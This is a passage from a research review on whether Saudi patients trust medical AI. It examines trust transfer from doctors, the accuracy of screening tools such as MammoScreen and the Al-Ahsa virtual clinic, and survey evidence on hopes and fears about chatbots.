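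| Reverse order | Closeness makes little difference | Disappointed patients who use chatbots trust it more |

### Evidence for trust transfer

Some of the best evidence for trust transfer comes from men whose own diagnosis had involved AI. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 who had low-grade or low-risk prostate cancer and whose MRI scans had been analysed with the help of AI. The men described past treatment that had gone well, such as hernia and joint operations, and they extended their trust in the staff to the tools the staff used. One said of trust in AI that "it really comes down to trust in the person". They did not need to understand the software if a doctor could explain it and vouch for it.

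Their trust did not extend to AI working alone. One man said he would treat an AI diagnosis only as a suggestion. The men thought AI already read scans more accurately than doctors or eventually would, but they still wanted a doctor to make the final decision and answer for mistakes. They also expected doctors to take the AI seriously. One man imagined a doctor dismissing an AI warning about a cancer that then grew, and said this would damage trust in the health system.

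Berger and colleagues call good past encounters a prerequisite for trust in AI. The interviews show that the men reasoned this way, but they don't show that trust in AI is impossible without such encounters. The researchers would have needed to interview men with bad experiences of healthcare too. All the participants had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis, and several had little idea of what it was or how doctors had used it.

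Nong and Ji (2025), in *Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust*, analysed a nationally representative survey of 2,039 American adults from mid-2023. Only 19.55% expected AI to improve their relationship with their doctor, and 30.28% expected it to improve their access to care. People who trusted their providers and the health system expected more benefit from AI, even after Nong and Ji adjusted for general attitudes to technology. The Riyadh survey did not measure those attitudes.

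Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, used data from the same survey. Most respondents (65.8%) had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. The odds of trusting it to do so were 4.29 times as high among people with high general trust in the system as among those with low trust. The ratio between the percentages in each group would be smaller. For example, if 20% of the low-trust group trusted the system with AI, about 52% of the high-trust group would.

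Some of this association comes from the question itself, because a person who distrusts a hospital will probably doubt that it can use anything responsibly, whether AI or a new scanner. The result is therefore good evidence that people judge a hospital's AI partly by the hospital, but little evidence of how they judge AI itself.

For *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) asked 275 people in Australia about AI-written summaries of medical consultations. 88.0% would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed the summary first, and 90.9% wanted clinicians to remain responsible for the accuracy of AI output. Only 16.4% had high or very high trust in healthcare AI. One participant without much trust in it still wrote, "I trust healthcare providers to choose AI technology that is ethical".

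The same survey is weaker evidence that a doctor's recommendation changes minds. In it, 70.2% would use the summaries if their doctor recommended them, and 64.4% said they were likely to consent to them when the question did not mention a doctor. The two questions were also worded differently in other ways, so even this six-point gap may not be due to the recommendation. Zhou and colleagues did not ask how well participants got on with their doctors, and 71% of the sample had a degree.

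These patients may not be transferring their trust in doctors to AI. In the opinion paper *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) argues that trust cannot simply pass from a clinician to an algorithm. Software cannot recognise a patient's fear or take moral responsibility for a decision, as a clinician can, so people need other reasons to rely on it, such as good design and clear accountability. The Norwegian men seem to have taken a similar view, since they left it to their doctors to judge the AI and did not trust it as they would trust a doctor. This explains why their trust largely disappeared when they imagined AI making a diagnosis alone.

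### What happens to the doctor

In a randomised experiment, a doctor's use of AI considerably harmed the doctor's reputation, which suggests that patients do not leave such judgements to their doctors. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, recruited 1,762 Americans online in June 2024 and asked them to imagine consulting "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI, and the other three read that the doctor used AI such as ChatGPT not at all, moderately or extensively.

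| What participants read | Average intention to see the doctor, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not use AI | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| The doctor uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Trust in the doctor also fell, both as a person and as a professional. The effect was similar across ages, sexes, education levels and political parties.

Chen and Cui combined the first two groups and compared them with the last two, which gives a standardised coefficient of −0.45. This probably overstates the effect of an ordinary doctor starting to use AI, because the doctor who explicitly avoided AI scored well above the one participants read nothing about. The fall from 0.50 to 0.34 is a better estimate, and it is still more than half a standard deviation.

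The experiment measured trust in a doctor, whereas the Riyadh survey measured trust in AI. Doctor M was also a stranger to the participants, so they had no relationship that AI could weaken and no established confidence to extend to the tool. The use of AI was one of the few things they knew about the doctor. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* suggests that some patients may take AI use as a sign of innovation and others as a sign of poor expertise. ChatGPT is also a general chatbot, and a patient could reasonably doubt a doctor who relies on it but welcome one who uses a tested medical device.

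People seem to react differently when they think of a doctor they know. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that participants in American focus groups generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Long relationships contributed to their trust in the doctor, whatever tools the doctor used. But people may be wrong about how they would react, and nobody in these groups had to choose between two doctors.

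A Dutch experiment found much smaller effects. For *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) surveyed 398 members of a hospital's patient panel in April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Participants read about either a premature baby who might have a dangerous infection or an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. In each case a doctor recommended treatment, with or without AI-based decision-support software. Trust in the doctor was high throughout, with medians of about 6 out of 7. In the baby's case, the median rating of the doctor's competence was 5.8 without the software and 5.6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arthritis case showed no effect.

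Women who read about the baby did rate the doctor's competence and integrity lower when the doctor used the software, while men did not. This result needs confirmation, because Zondag and colleagues tested whether five characteristics, including sex and age, altered the effect on three kinds of trust in two stories. With that many comparisons, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. The contrast with Chen and Cui is also hard to interpret, because the studies differ in country, year, type of AI and participants. The Dutch participants were current or former hospital patients who had agreed to support the hospital's research.

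Trust also depends on how the doctor uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, ran two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people, based on stories about eye clinics. In the first, participants rated their trust in the medical decision at an average of 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features in an image, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment found the same gap when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, but not when the doctor had first assessed the images alone. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

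These results support part of the threat explanation, since people object when AI appears to take over a doctor's judgement. For the explanation to hold, patients who are close to their doctors must also object more than others, which none of these experiments tested. Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in unfamiliar clinics or said the regular doctor was on leave, so that participants' feelings about their own doctors would not affect the results.

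The fear that AI will make care colder may also depend on knowing that AI is involved. Zhou and colleagues showed their Australian participants two short summaries of the same consultation, one by a general practitioner and one by AI, without saying which was which. Of these participants, 61.8% found the AI summary more empathetic, 70.9% would have preferred to receive it, and only 53.8% correctly identified it as written by AI. The test used a single pair of texts, and a warm summary cannot replace time with a doctor.

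### Whether disappointed patients turn to AI

Little direct evidence supports the reverse-order explanation. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who thought that AI assessments agreed with their doctors' judgement tended to trust their doctors more. Disagreements were uncommon, and most participants responded to them by asking for clarification, reconsidering the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation or seeing another doctor. Patients interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* trusted chatbots more when the answers matched what their doctors had said and less when they conflicted.

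Patients in both studies used their doctors to check AI, which does not suggest that they had given up on doctors. A patient like Fahad might behave differently. Someone who had stopped seeing doctors would have no doctor's advice to compare with the chatbot's answers.

Nong and Platt found that Americans who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust their health system to use AI responsibly, with an odds ratio of 0.66. Bad experiences therefore do not generally make people trust AI more. However, the question was about AI controlled by the system that had treated them badly, so the survey could not show whether they would trust a chatbot on their own phone more than a doctor.

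Two features of the Riyadh data fit the reverse-order explanation. The relationship score identifies poor relationships better than very close ones, and the survey did not measure AI use, which could be related to both the relationship score and the score for trust in AI. Chen and Cui found that a doctor's use of AI put off frequent AI users less than other people. If frequent users in Riyadh also tended to be critical of their doctors, the survey would show patients who were closer to their doctors trusting AI less, even if closeness had no effect.

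### AI with a doctor and AI without one

The positive findings from Norway, the United States and Australia all concern AI that a doctor or health system uses or supervises. Attitudes to AI acting alone are less favourable, sometimes among the same people. Respondents in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* were almost evenly split on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI, but they clearly preferred to have a human doctor, rather than an AI, responsible for their care. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* summarises interviews with Danish patients who highly trusted their general practitioners and would share their data with AI that supported those doctors, but not with AI that replaced them.

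The Riyadh questionnaire did not clearly separate AI that advises patients in place of a doctor from AI that a doctor uses. Alharbi and colleagues say their measure covers AI as a supportive tool in healthcare decisions, but the three statements on the original scale do not specify whom the AI supports. One patient might have pictured a chatbot replacing her doctor's advice, while another pictured software on the doctor's computer.

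An invented example shows how this could produce a negative result even if trust transfer is real. Suppose 80% of patients think of a chatbot, and in this group each extra point of closeness to the doctor goes with 0.5 points less trust in AI. The other 20% think of a tool their doctor uses, and in this group each extra point goes with 0.3 points more trust. If both groups rate their doctors similarly, the survey will find roughly the average of the two associations:

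0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.34

This happens to equal the published coefficient, but many other combinations would give the same figure. The average would not apply to either group. A clinic that used it to predict how patients would respond to its own eye-screening program would expect its most loyal patients to resist the program, when they might be the first to accept it.

### Saudi evidence and cultural explanations

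Research on this question in Saudi Arabia is scarce. Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, searched two databases in December 2025 and found 21 eligible studies, one of them Saudi. In 13 of the 21, participants gave their views about AI in general rather than about a system in use.

Saudi patients' views of their doctors also seem to vary considerably. The Riyadh patients rated their relationship with their doctor far more highly than Saudi women with chronic diseases did in an earlier study. The scores cover more than trust, but the gap between them is a reason not to assume that Saudi patients are unusually attached to their doctors.

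*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of Saudi health consumers, found that most preferred not to tell their doctors about health advice from AI. They may have been using AI as an alternative to a doctor, as in the reverse-order explanation. They may just as easily have valued their relationship with the doctor and feared disapproval.

The survey collected no data that could test whether Saudi culture explains the Riyadh result. Continuity of care is one possible explanation, since a patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years may have less use for AI than one who sees whoever is on duty. Alharbi and colleagues counted recent visits but did not ask whether patients saw the same doctor each time. They also did not ask about relatives. Where families share medical decisions, a daughter who consults a chatbot for her father could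 affect his trust in AI more than his doctor does.

Preferences about a doctor's sex could lower or raise trust in AI. A woman who has found a female doctor she is comfortable with might see AI as a threat to that relationship, while another might welcome AI that spares her an examination by a man. The survey did not record the doctor's sex. Even if women in Riyadh do trust AI less than men do, the reason need not be specific to Saudi Arabia, since American women were also less likely than men to trust their health system to use AI responsibly.

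Religious ethics might affect trust in AI if patients believe that a human must be responsible for a medical decision. However, the Norwegian men and nine in ten of the Australians also wanted a human to be responsible, and neither study linked this to religion. The trade publication HealthITAnalytics reports an American experiment in which people who considered religion important were less likely to choose AI. A nudge from a primary care provider made people in the experiment more likely to choose it, but neither result shows how Saudi Muslims would respond.

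### An experiment to separate the explanations

To choose between the four explanations, researchers could keep a tool's accuracy constant and vary who uses it. They could draw patients at random from the appointment lists of Saudi primary care centres and first ask about their relationship with their regular doctor, their use of chatbots and their attitudes to technology. A week later, each patient would read one of four versions of a story about the eye-screening program:

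- The patient's regular doctor uses the program and explains the result.
- A doctor the patient has never met uses it.
- The patient uses it alone, through a phone app.
- The regular doctor examines the photographs without it.

Patients would then rate their trust in the program and in the doctor, where each was present. They would also say whether they needed such a program and whether they feared losing contact with their doctor. If close patients trusted the program more than others did only when their own doctor used it, that would support trust transfer. Under substitution, close patients would see little need for the app. If they distrusted the program even when their own doctor used it, and feared losing contact, threat would be the better explanation. Comparing the first and last versions would show whether AI damages trust in a familiar doctor as it did for Doctor M.

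This would take about 1,600 patients, roughly three times the number in the Riyadh analysis. A rough calculation suggests that if the association between closeness and trust differed by 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, about 400 patients per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questioning the same patients again six months later would help to test the reverse-order explanation, by showing whether patients with poor relationships went on to use chatbots more, or whether chatbot users went on to rate their doctors lower.

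Researchers could test the cultural explanations with a method that Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They showed 3,000 Americans six pairs of imaginary clinic visits, all involving AI, and varied several features of each visit at random. Participants were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. That clinician had no history with the patient, but a Saudi version could offer a regular doctor, an unfamiliar doctor or none, and also vary the doctor's sex and whether a relative attends.

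Stories cannot create a real relationship with a doctor, though. A clinic with enough staff could randomly assign new patients either to one regular doctor or to whichever doctor was free, and introduce the screening program a year later. Any difference in trust between the two groups would come from having a regular doctor rather than from the kind of patient who stays with one.

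## Whether proven accuracy makes people trust a clinical tool

In experiments, people trust AI more after reading that it works well, and many choose it over a doctor when it is clearly more accurate. Saudi patients rarely have the information to make that choice. Few accuracy figures have been published for AI tools on Saudi patients, and the most detailed come from research in which no patients were asked about trust.

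### Accuracy tests on Saudi patients

One of the most detailed tests involves mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Mammographic Detection of Breast Cancer*, Aljondi, Alghamdi and colleagues (2023) ran a program called MammoScreen on 378 screening examinations done at government hospitals in Jeddah from 2017 to 2021. They compared the program's results and the radiologists' reports with biopsies or, where there was no biopsy, with later check-ups.

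| | MammoScreen | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 180 | 167 | 180 |
| False alarms, out of 198 examinations without cancer | 16 | 64 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 92.8% | 100% |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free examinations correctly cleared) | 91.9% | 67.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Aljondi and colleagues conclude that the program performed better than the radiologists. It raised a quarter as many false alarms but missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught. In overall accuracy, a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall count equally, but few patients would consider them equally bad.

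The radiologists' perfect sensitivity is partly due to the study's method. A cancer they missed would count against them only if it was found later, and some women were followed for as little as six months. The method also partly explains their low specificity, because the researchers counted a rating of "probably benign" as a positive result.

The researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a test scores a random case with the disease above a random case without it. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The reported AUC is 0.923 for the program and 0.838 for the radiologists. When a test has only two possible results, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both figures equal this average, (0.928 + 0.919) ÷ 2 for the program and (1.000 + 0.677) ÷ 2 for the radiologists, so they add no information beyond the sensitivity and specificity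 already in the table.

When the program flagged a mammogram in Jeddah, it was right 91.3% of the time, but nearly half of these examinations showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. If 5 of every 1,000 women had cancer, the program would flag about 85 women per 1,000 at the same sensitivity and specificity, and only about 5 of those 85 would have the disease. A hospital that quoted the 91.3% to women at a screening clinic would therefore badly mislead them.

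Aljondi and colleagues recommend the program as a support for radiologists, but they tested it on its own. They cite an earlier test in which 14 radiologists read mammograms with and without MammoScreen. Their average AUC was 0.769 without it and 0.797 with it, a modest gain. In *When performance is not enough*, Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023) complain that most research on clinical prediction stops once a model has passed its tests, without checking whether it helps doctors make better decisions.

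The researchers ran MammoScreen on old, anonymous images of women in Jeddah and had no contact with them, so the program did not affect their care. One author works for Therapixel, the French company that makes MammoScreen. The researchers used a version that received US clearance in 2019, so a current one might do considerably better.

For diabetic eye disease, announcements of AI screening are easier to find than results. BMJ's *Large scale AI based diabetic tele-retinopathy screening project in Saudi Arabia* (2024) describes a programme in which the National Guard's health service screened more than 90,000 patients in three years. Despite the title, the programme was not yet using AI. That was planned for a third phase, when the service expected AI to mark 10–15% of images as abnormal and send only those to eye specialists. No specialist would check the other 85–90%, so the number of diseased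 eyes the AI missed would matter a great deal.

Other projects range from planned trials to stations already in use. Zawya's *1st clinical AI study of diabetic retinopathy announced at Global AI Summit* reports plans to test a Saudi eye-screening system at local clinics, and Hail Health Cluster's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Early Detection of Eye Complications in Diabetics* is the registration of another trial. According to Arab News' *Visionary AI eye-screening to boost Saudi healthcare*, the company Eyenai already runs stations in Riyadh. Hassan's (2026) *SFDA approves Saudi-developed AI-enabled medical software for dental and ophthalmic diagnosis* reports that in September 2026 the Saudi Food and Drug Authority approved Saudi-made AI software for dental and eye diagnosis. Approval may reassure patients, but it does not show how many cases the software misses.

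Chest X-ray software has probably reached more people. Lunit (2025), a South Korean company, announced that Seha Virtual Hospital had used its program during that year's Hajj pilgrimage. AuntMinnie's *Lunit installs AI suite in Saudi Arabian hospital* reports that the company's chest and breast tools would go to more than 170 Saudi medical sites. Clinical Trials Arena summarises an independent comparison of 12 products, in which the chest program detected 89.9% of tuberculosis cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 67.7% of people without it. Its accuracy could well differ among pilgrims, who come from more than 160 countries and may have pneumonia or other infections instead.

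Large tests are possible in the region. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening* describes a test of a different program on over a million chest X-rays in Abu Dhabi. The program had a false negative rate of 1.57%, compared with 1.85% for radiologists.

### The AI clinic in Al-Ahsa

In the most ambitious Saudi trial, a program does much of a doctor's job. In April 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI and the Saudi hospital group Almoosa opened a pilot clinic in Al-Ahsa, in the east of the country. According to EnterpriseAM, patients report their symptoms on a tablet to a virtual doctor called Dr Hua, which asks follow-up questions and analyses X-rays and heart traces that human assistants take. Dr Hua then proposes a treatment plan, which a human doctor reviews and signs without seeing the patient. Other doctors stand by for emergencies.

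The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reports that Dr Hua covers about 30 respiratory conditions, such as asthma and sore throats, and that the pilot is meant to produce data for regulatory approval. The Siasat Daily's *World’s first AI doctor clinic opens in Saudi Arabia* reports that, according to the chief executive, the error rate in testing was below 0.3%.

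That figure is hard to assess without knowing who the test patients were and what counted as an error. The number of cases also matters, because a system that makes no errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Synyi would need about 1,000 consecutive cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.3%. The choice of judge matters too, because a doctor who reads Dr Hua's plan before forming an opinion may be inclined to agree with it, and one who never meets the patient cannot hear a wheeze that the program failed to ask about.

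*For AI health care to be successful* (Alshamsan, 2025) still described the clinic in October 2025 as a trial in which doctors reviewed every plan. No results on accuracy or patients' opinions appear to be public. A survey of those patients would need careful wording, because someone who follows Dr Hua's advice may be trusting the doctor who signed it rather than the AI.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on a more cautious arrangement, in which patients at a primary care practice talked to an AI before an urgent visit and then saw a clinician. The researchers judged this safe and feasible. They want further safety studies, including studies of patients nobody has screened beforehand, before an AI assesses patients on its own.

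### Is being as good as a doctor enough?

Experiments can isolate the effect of accuracy because the researchers decide what participants read about it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported a series of such experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In one, they offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the students read that both were equally accurate. In other experiments, participants responded less to differences in performance when the provider was a machine than when it was a person.

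The researchers traced this resistance to *uniqueness neglect*, people's worry that a machine will treat them as an average case and overlook what is particular to them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI as tailoring care to the individual, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

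Uniqueness neglect might also help explain why Riyadh patients who were close to their doctors trusted AI less. A patient whose doctor remembers her history and family has a clear idea of what a machine might overlook. Alharbi and colleagues did not ask about this.

Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 with a short commentary based on the original data. They pointed to comparisons in which participants knew how accurate both providers were and preferred AI when it was better than the human. Longoni and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. In their view, people weigh their resistance to AI against other considerations, such as cost and performance.

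With that clarification the two positions are largely compatible. A simple version of the choice, with accuracy as the only other consideration, is

preference for AI = accuracy of AI − accuracy of doctor − *p*

where *p* is the penalty that a patient applies to AI, in percentage points of accuracy. Suppose that *p* is 6 and the doctor is right 85% of the time. An AI that is also right 85% of the time scores −6, so the patient chooses the doctor. At 89% the AI scores −2 and still loses, despite being more accurate. At 95% it scores 4 and wins. Longoni and colleagues' students faced a choice like the first, and Pezzo and Beckstead drew attention to choices like the last.

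A clinic needs to know how far an AI tool must outperform doctors before patients will accept it, and that seems to depend on the tool's role. If patients' resistance disappears when AI only supports a doctor, a tool used that way would need to outperform doctors by little or nothing.

Real accuracy is also harder to summarise than the single percentages in experiments like these suggest. Two correct descriptions of MammoScreen could lead a woman in Jeddah to different choices. She might well choose the program if she heard that it was right 92% of the time and the radiologists 83%, but she might not if she heard that it had missed 13 cancers and the radiologists none.

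Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the size of *p* but do not settle it. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, stories describing good or bad performance changed trust a great deal, but participants did not have to choose between AI and a person. Chen and Cui varied how much a doctor used AI but not how well it worked, so participants had to guess its quality, and many evidently guessed that it was poor. Schaffernak and colleagues' participants feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, which is a concern about the accuracy of the doctor and the software together.

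Bracic and colleagues' choice experiment comes closest to a method for measuring *p*. It found that a clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. If ten extra points of accuracy raised that chance by 9.2 points in a similar experiment, a clinician's presence would be worth about 20 points of accuracy to the average participant. A Saudi version could estimate this trade-off separately for eye screening, mammography and a virtual doctor.

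### Accuracy and acceptance among real patients

Research with patients suggests that their beliefs about an AI tool's performance affect whether they accept it at least as much as human contact does. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies from 19 countries and concluded that acceptance depended mainly on whether patients expected a tool to be useful and easy to use. Reduced human contact put patients off, and they were more willing to accept AI when it came with better communication with clinicians. Other barriers included cost, privacy concerns and distrust of algorithms.

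This ranking is less certain than it sounds. The studies were too different to combine statistically, so Shi and colleagues converted numerical results into themes and grouped them with interview material. A concern can come up in many studies without having much effect on anyone's decision. Distrust of algorithms is also an odd cause to list, because it doesn't explain why patients distrust them.

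Only two of the 61 studies were randomised trials, and Shi and colleagues excluded research that tested only whether AI worked. They could therefore describe how well patients believe AI performs, but could not show whether patients trust accurate tools more than inaccurate ones.

*Applying the UTAUT2 framework to patients' attitudes toward healthcare task shifting* (Huang, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence on both accuracy and acceptance from the same 100 patients. All had at least one symptom of heart failure and had come to the National Heart Centre Singapore for an ultrasound scan. Each had the usual scan by a trained specialist and a second one by a novice. The novice moved the probe with guidance from AI, and software then measured how well the heart was pumping. The novice and the AI together detected weak pumping with an AUC of 0.880 (95% confidence interval 0.802 to 0.958),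 using the specialist's scan as the standard.

Patients then rated statements from 1 to 5. Trust in the results of the AI-guided scan averaged 3.71. Trust in the person performing it was higher, averaging 4.14, even though that person had no previous ultrasound experience and depended on the AI.

These ratings cannot show that accuracy produced trust. Everyone had the same kind of scan, and patients answered before the researchers had established how reliable the method was, so their answers would have been the same if the AUC had turned out to be 0.70.

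Huang and colleagues also report that organisational support and enjoyment predicted willingness to use AI screening more strongly than beliefs about performance did. Their statistics are inconsistent, so until the inconsistencies are resolved, this ranking is weak evidence that accuracy is not enough. They write that their model explains 85% of the variation in willingness, but given the correlations in their table, which are between 0.10 and 0.33, the five beliefs could explain only about 22%. They also give the correlation between support and enjoyment as 0.992 in the text and 0.236 in the table.

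### When more trust does harm

Patients who worry about uniqueness neglect may be right to doubt that a tool's average accuracy applies to them. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* describes a test of an eye-screening program on 1,051 people with diabetes. The program flagged all 25 patients whose disease was serious enough for referral, along with 246 others. False alarms were more common among people under 65 and those with type 1 diabetes. Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested another program on Indigenous Australians because such systems can perform worse in ethnic minorities.

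Saudi evidence on group differences comes from human readers. In *Radiological Findings of Chest X-Rays During the Hajj Seasons* (Alsaleh, Almosabahi and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists independently reread pilgrims' X-rays. From the paper's figures, their readings conflicted for about 7.3% of women and 4.7% of men, and nobody knows which readings were correct. Researchers often judge AI software against radiologists' opinions, so more disagreement between radiologists about women's X-rays makes any accuracy figure for women less certain. Alsaleh and colleagues also cite research in which AI models were 6.8–7.8% less accurate for female patients.

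An invented example shows the danger of trust that does not follow such differences. A clinic uses a program to screen 1,000 diabetic patients with cataracts and 1,000 without. A cataract clouds the lens of the eye and can blur the photograph, so the program misses more disease in the patients with cataracts. Both groups are equally happy with the clinic, so they trust the program equally. When it finds nothing, 80% of patients in each group go home reassured. The other 20% still see an eye specialist, who finds any disease the program missed.

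| | Without cataracts | With cataracts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have eye disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the program misses | 5 | 30 |
| Patients reassured by a negative result | 80% | 80% |
| Cases left untreated | 4 | 24 |

Patients with cataracts suffer six times as much harm, but a trust survey would show no difference between the groups. Suppose the clinic then shortens its waiting times, satisfaction rises, and 90% of patients in each group accept a negative result. The expected number of untreated cases rises from 28 to 31.5, with 3 of the additional 3.5 among patients with cataracts, so more people will lose their sight even though the clinic's service and trust scores have improved.

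Lowering trust among all patients would waste specialist visits. If the program correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients in each group, the sceptical 20% in the group without cataracts make 163 visits, which uncover one missed case. In the group with cataracts, they make 168 visits, which uncover six missed cases.

Calibrated trust would make patients more sceptical of results that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that every patient without cataracts accepts a negative result, but only 60% of those with cataracts do. Average trust is still 80%, and specialists see 336 patients instead of 331. But untreated cases fall from 28 to 23, with 5 among patients without cataracts and 18 among those with cataracts.

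Patients cannot make this adjustment alone, because they don't know the error rates. The clinic would have to test the program on each group and tell patients the results, or send everyone with cataracts straight to a specialist. Aljondi and colleagues recorded breast density, which can hide tumours on a mammogram, but their main accuracy figures are for the whole sample. With separate figures, women with dense breasts could better judge how far to rely on the program.

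The same reasoning applies to the age gap in Riyadh, where older patients trusted AI much less than younger ones. Some of that caution would be justified for an eye-screening program that performs poorly with cataracts, which become more common with age. Younger patients would have more reason to doubt a positive result from the program that raised more false alarms among people under 65. A clinic that wants its older patients to trust AI more should first find out how well its own tools work on them.

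## What Saudi patients and the public hope for and fear

Saudis who answer surveys about medical AI mostly hope for quicker, easier access to health information. Many already use chatbots for this, although in the survey that asked, fewer than half of respondents considered the answers accurate or safe. Many also worry about privacy, wrong advice and losing contact with doctors, but they are often willing to use AI anyway.

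### ChatGPT in Asir

*Public awareness, trust, perceived usefulness, and willingness to use ChatGPT for healthcare* (Kandasamy, Orayj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 429 adults in Asir, a southern region with both cities and villages, between November 2025 and January 2026. It recruited them through WhatsApp, Twitter and Telegram. Of the respondents, 70.4% had used ChatGPT, apparently counting use for any purpose. That is well above the telecoms regulator's figure for AI use among Saudi internet users, so the sample probably leans towards people who like technology.

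Respondents were more convinced that ChatGPT was useful than that it was right.

| Statement about ChatGPT | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Supports patient education | 68.1% |
| Improves access to information | 68.1% |
| Assists health professionals | 61.8% |
| Helps patients understand their conditions | 60.4% |
| Provides accurate health information | 40.3% |
| Provides safe advice | 35.7% |

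Even so, 61.8% were willing to use it for health purposes, and 53.4% thought it should be part of healthcare. In a regression, willingness rose with awareness (standardised coefficient 0.41) and trust (0.36), and fell slightly with perceived risk (−0.12).

The "trust" in this result is the average of all six statements in the table, four of which are about usefulness. Someone who rates the four usefulness statements 4 out of 5 and the last two 1 scores 3.0, the same as someone who rates every statement 3. But the first person finds ChatGPT helpful and dangerous, while the second has no strong opinion. The study therefore cannot show whether people are willing to use ChatGPT because they trust it or because they find it useful.

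A survey in Jordan kept the two apart. Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues (2026), in *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, report on 500 patients whom research staff interviewed at seven hospitals between July and October 2025. Usefulness averaged 3.97 out of 5 and trust 3.57, with a correlation of 0.55 between them. Readiness to accept AI had a correlation of 0.48 with trust and 0.44 with usefulness. The two-predictor formula used earlier for the Riyadh clinics gives the separate contribution of each:

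trust: (0.48 − 0.44 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55²) = 0.34

usefulness: (0.44 − 0.48 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55²) = 0.25

Both seem to matter in Jordan. The figure for trust may be somewhat inflated, because one of the trust statements, about being comfortable relying on AI that a doctor recommends, is close to a measure of readiness itself. In Turkey, *Development and Examination of the Psychometric Properties* also reports high scores for usefulness and lower scores for trust.

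The awareness result from Asir is also hard to interpret. Kandasamy and colleagues measured awareness with statements about understanding what chatbots are, telling ChatGPT from its rivals, having had AI training and knowing that Saudi healthcare already uses AI. People who had used ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on awareness and 0.73 higher on willingness, but the regression did not control for past use. Awareness may predict willingness largely because people who already use ChatGPT know more about it and intend to keep using it.

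Some of the published figures also conflict. The regression reportedly explains 18.2% of the variation in willingness, but coefficients of this size would explain about 34% if the predictors were unrelated, and more if aware people also tended to be trusting. The six statements average 3.51, but the trust scores for the four age groups average about 3.27. The percentages in the table are more dependable than the coefficients.

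### From imagined machines to everyday chatbots

Respondents to earlier surveys often had to imagine the technology. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, researchers surveyed 382 patients waiting for scans at a teaching hospital in Riyadh. They used a five-point scale on which higher scores were meant to show a more negative view of AI. Distrust averaged 3.16, close to neutral. Personal interaction averaged 4.06 and wanting to understand the procedure averaged 4.08, and the researchers interpreted these scores as a preference for doctors over AI.

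That reading goes too far, because one statement about the procedure was that it is important to get scan results as quickly as possible, and a patient who strongly agrees with this might welcome AI. Patients did tend to expect AI to shorten waiting times, with an average agreement of 3.70 after undoing the reversed scoring.

*Artificial Intelligence and Patient Autonomy in Obesity Treatment Decisions* (Alanzi, Alhajri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who already knew about AI assistants: 273 patients with obesity and 129 physicians and dieticians. Trust in AI averaged 2.78 among the patients and 3.01 among the professionals. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many patients trusted AI more than the typical professional did.

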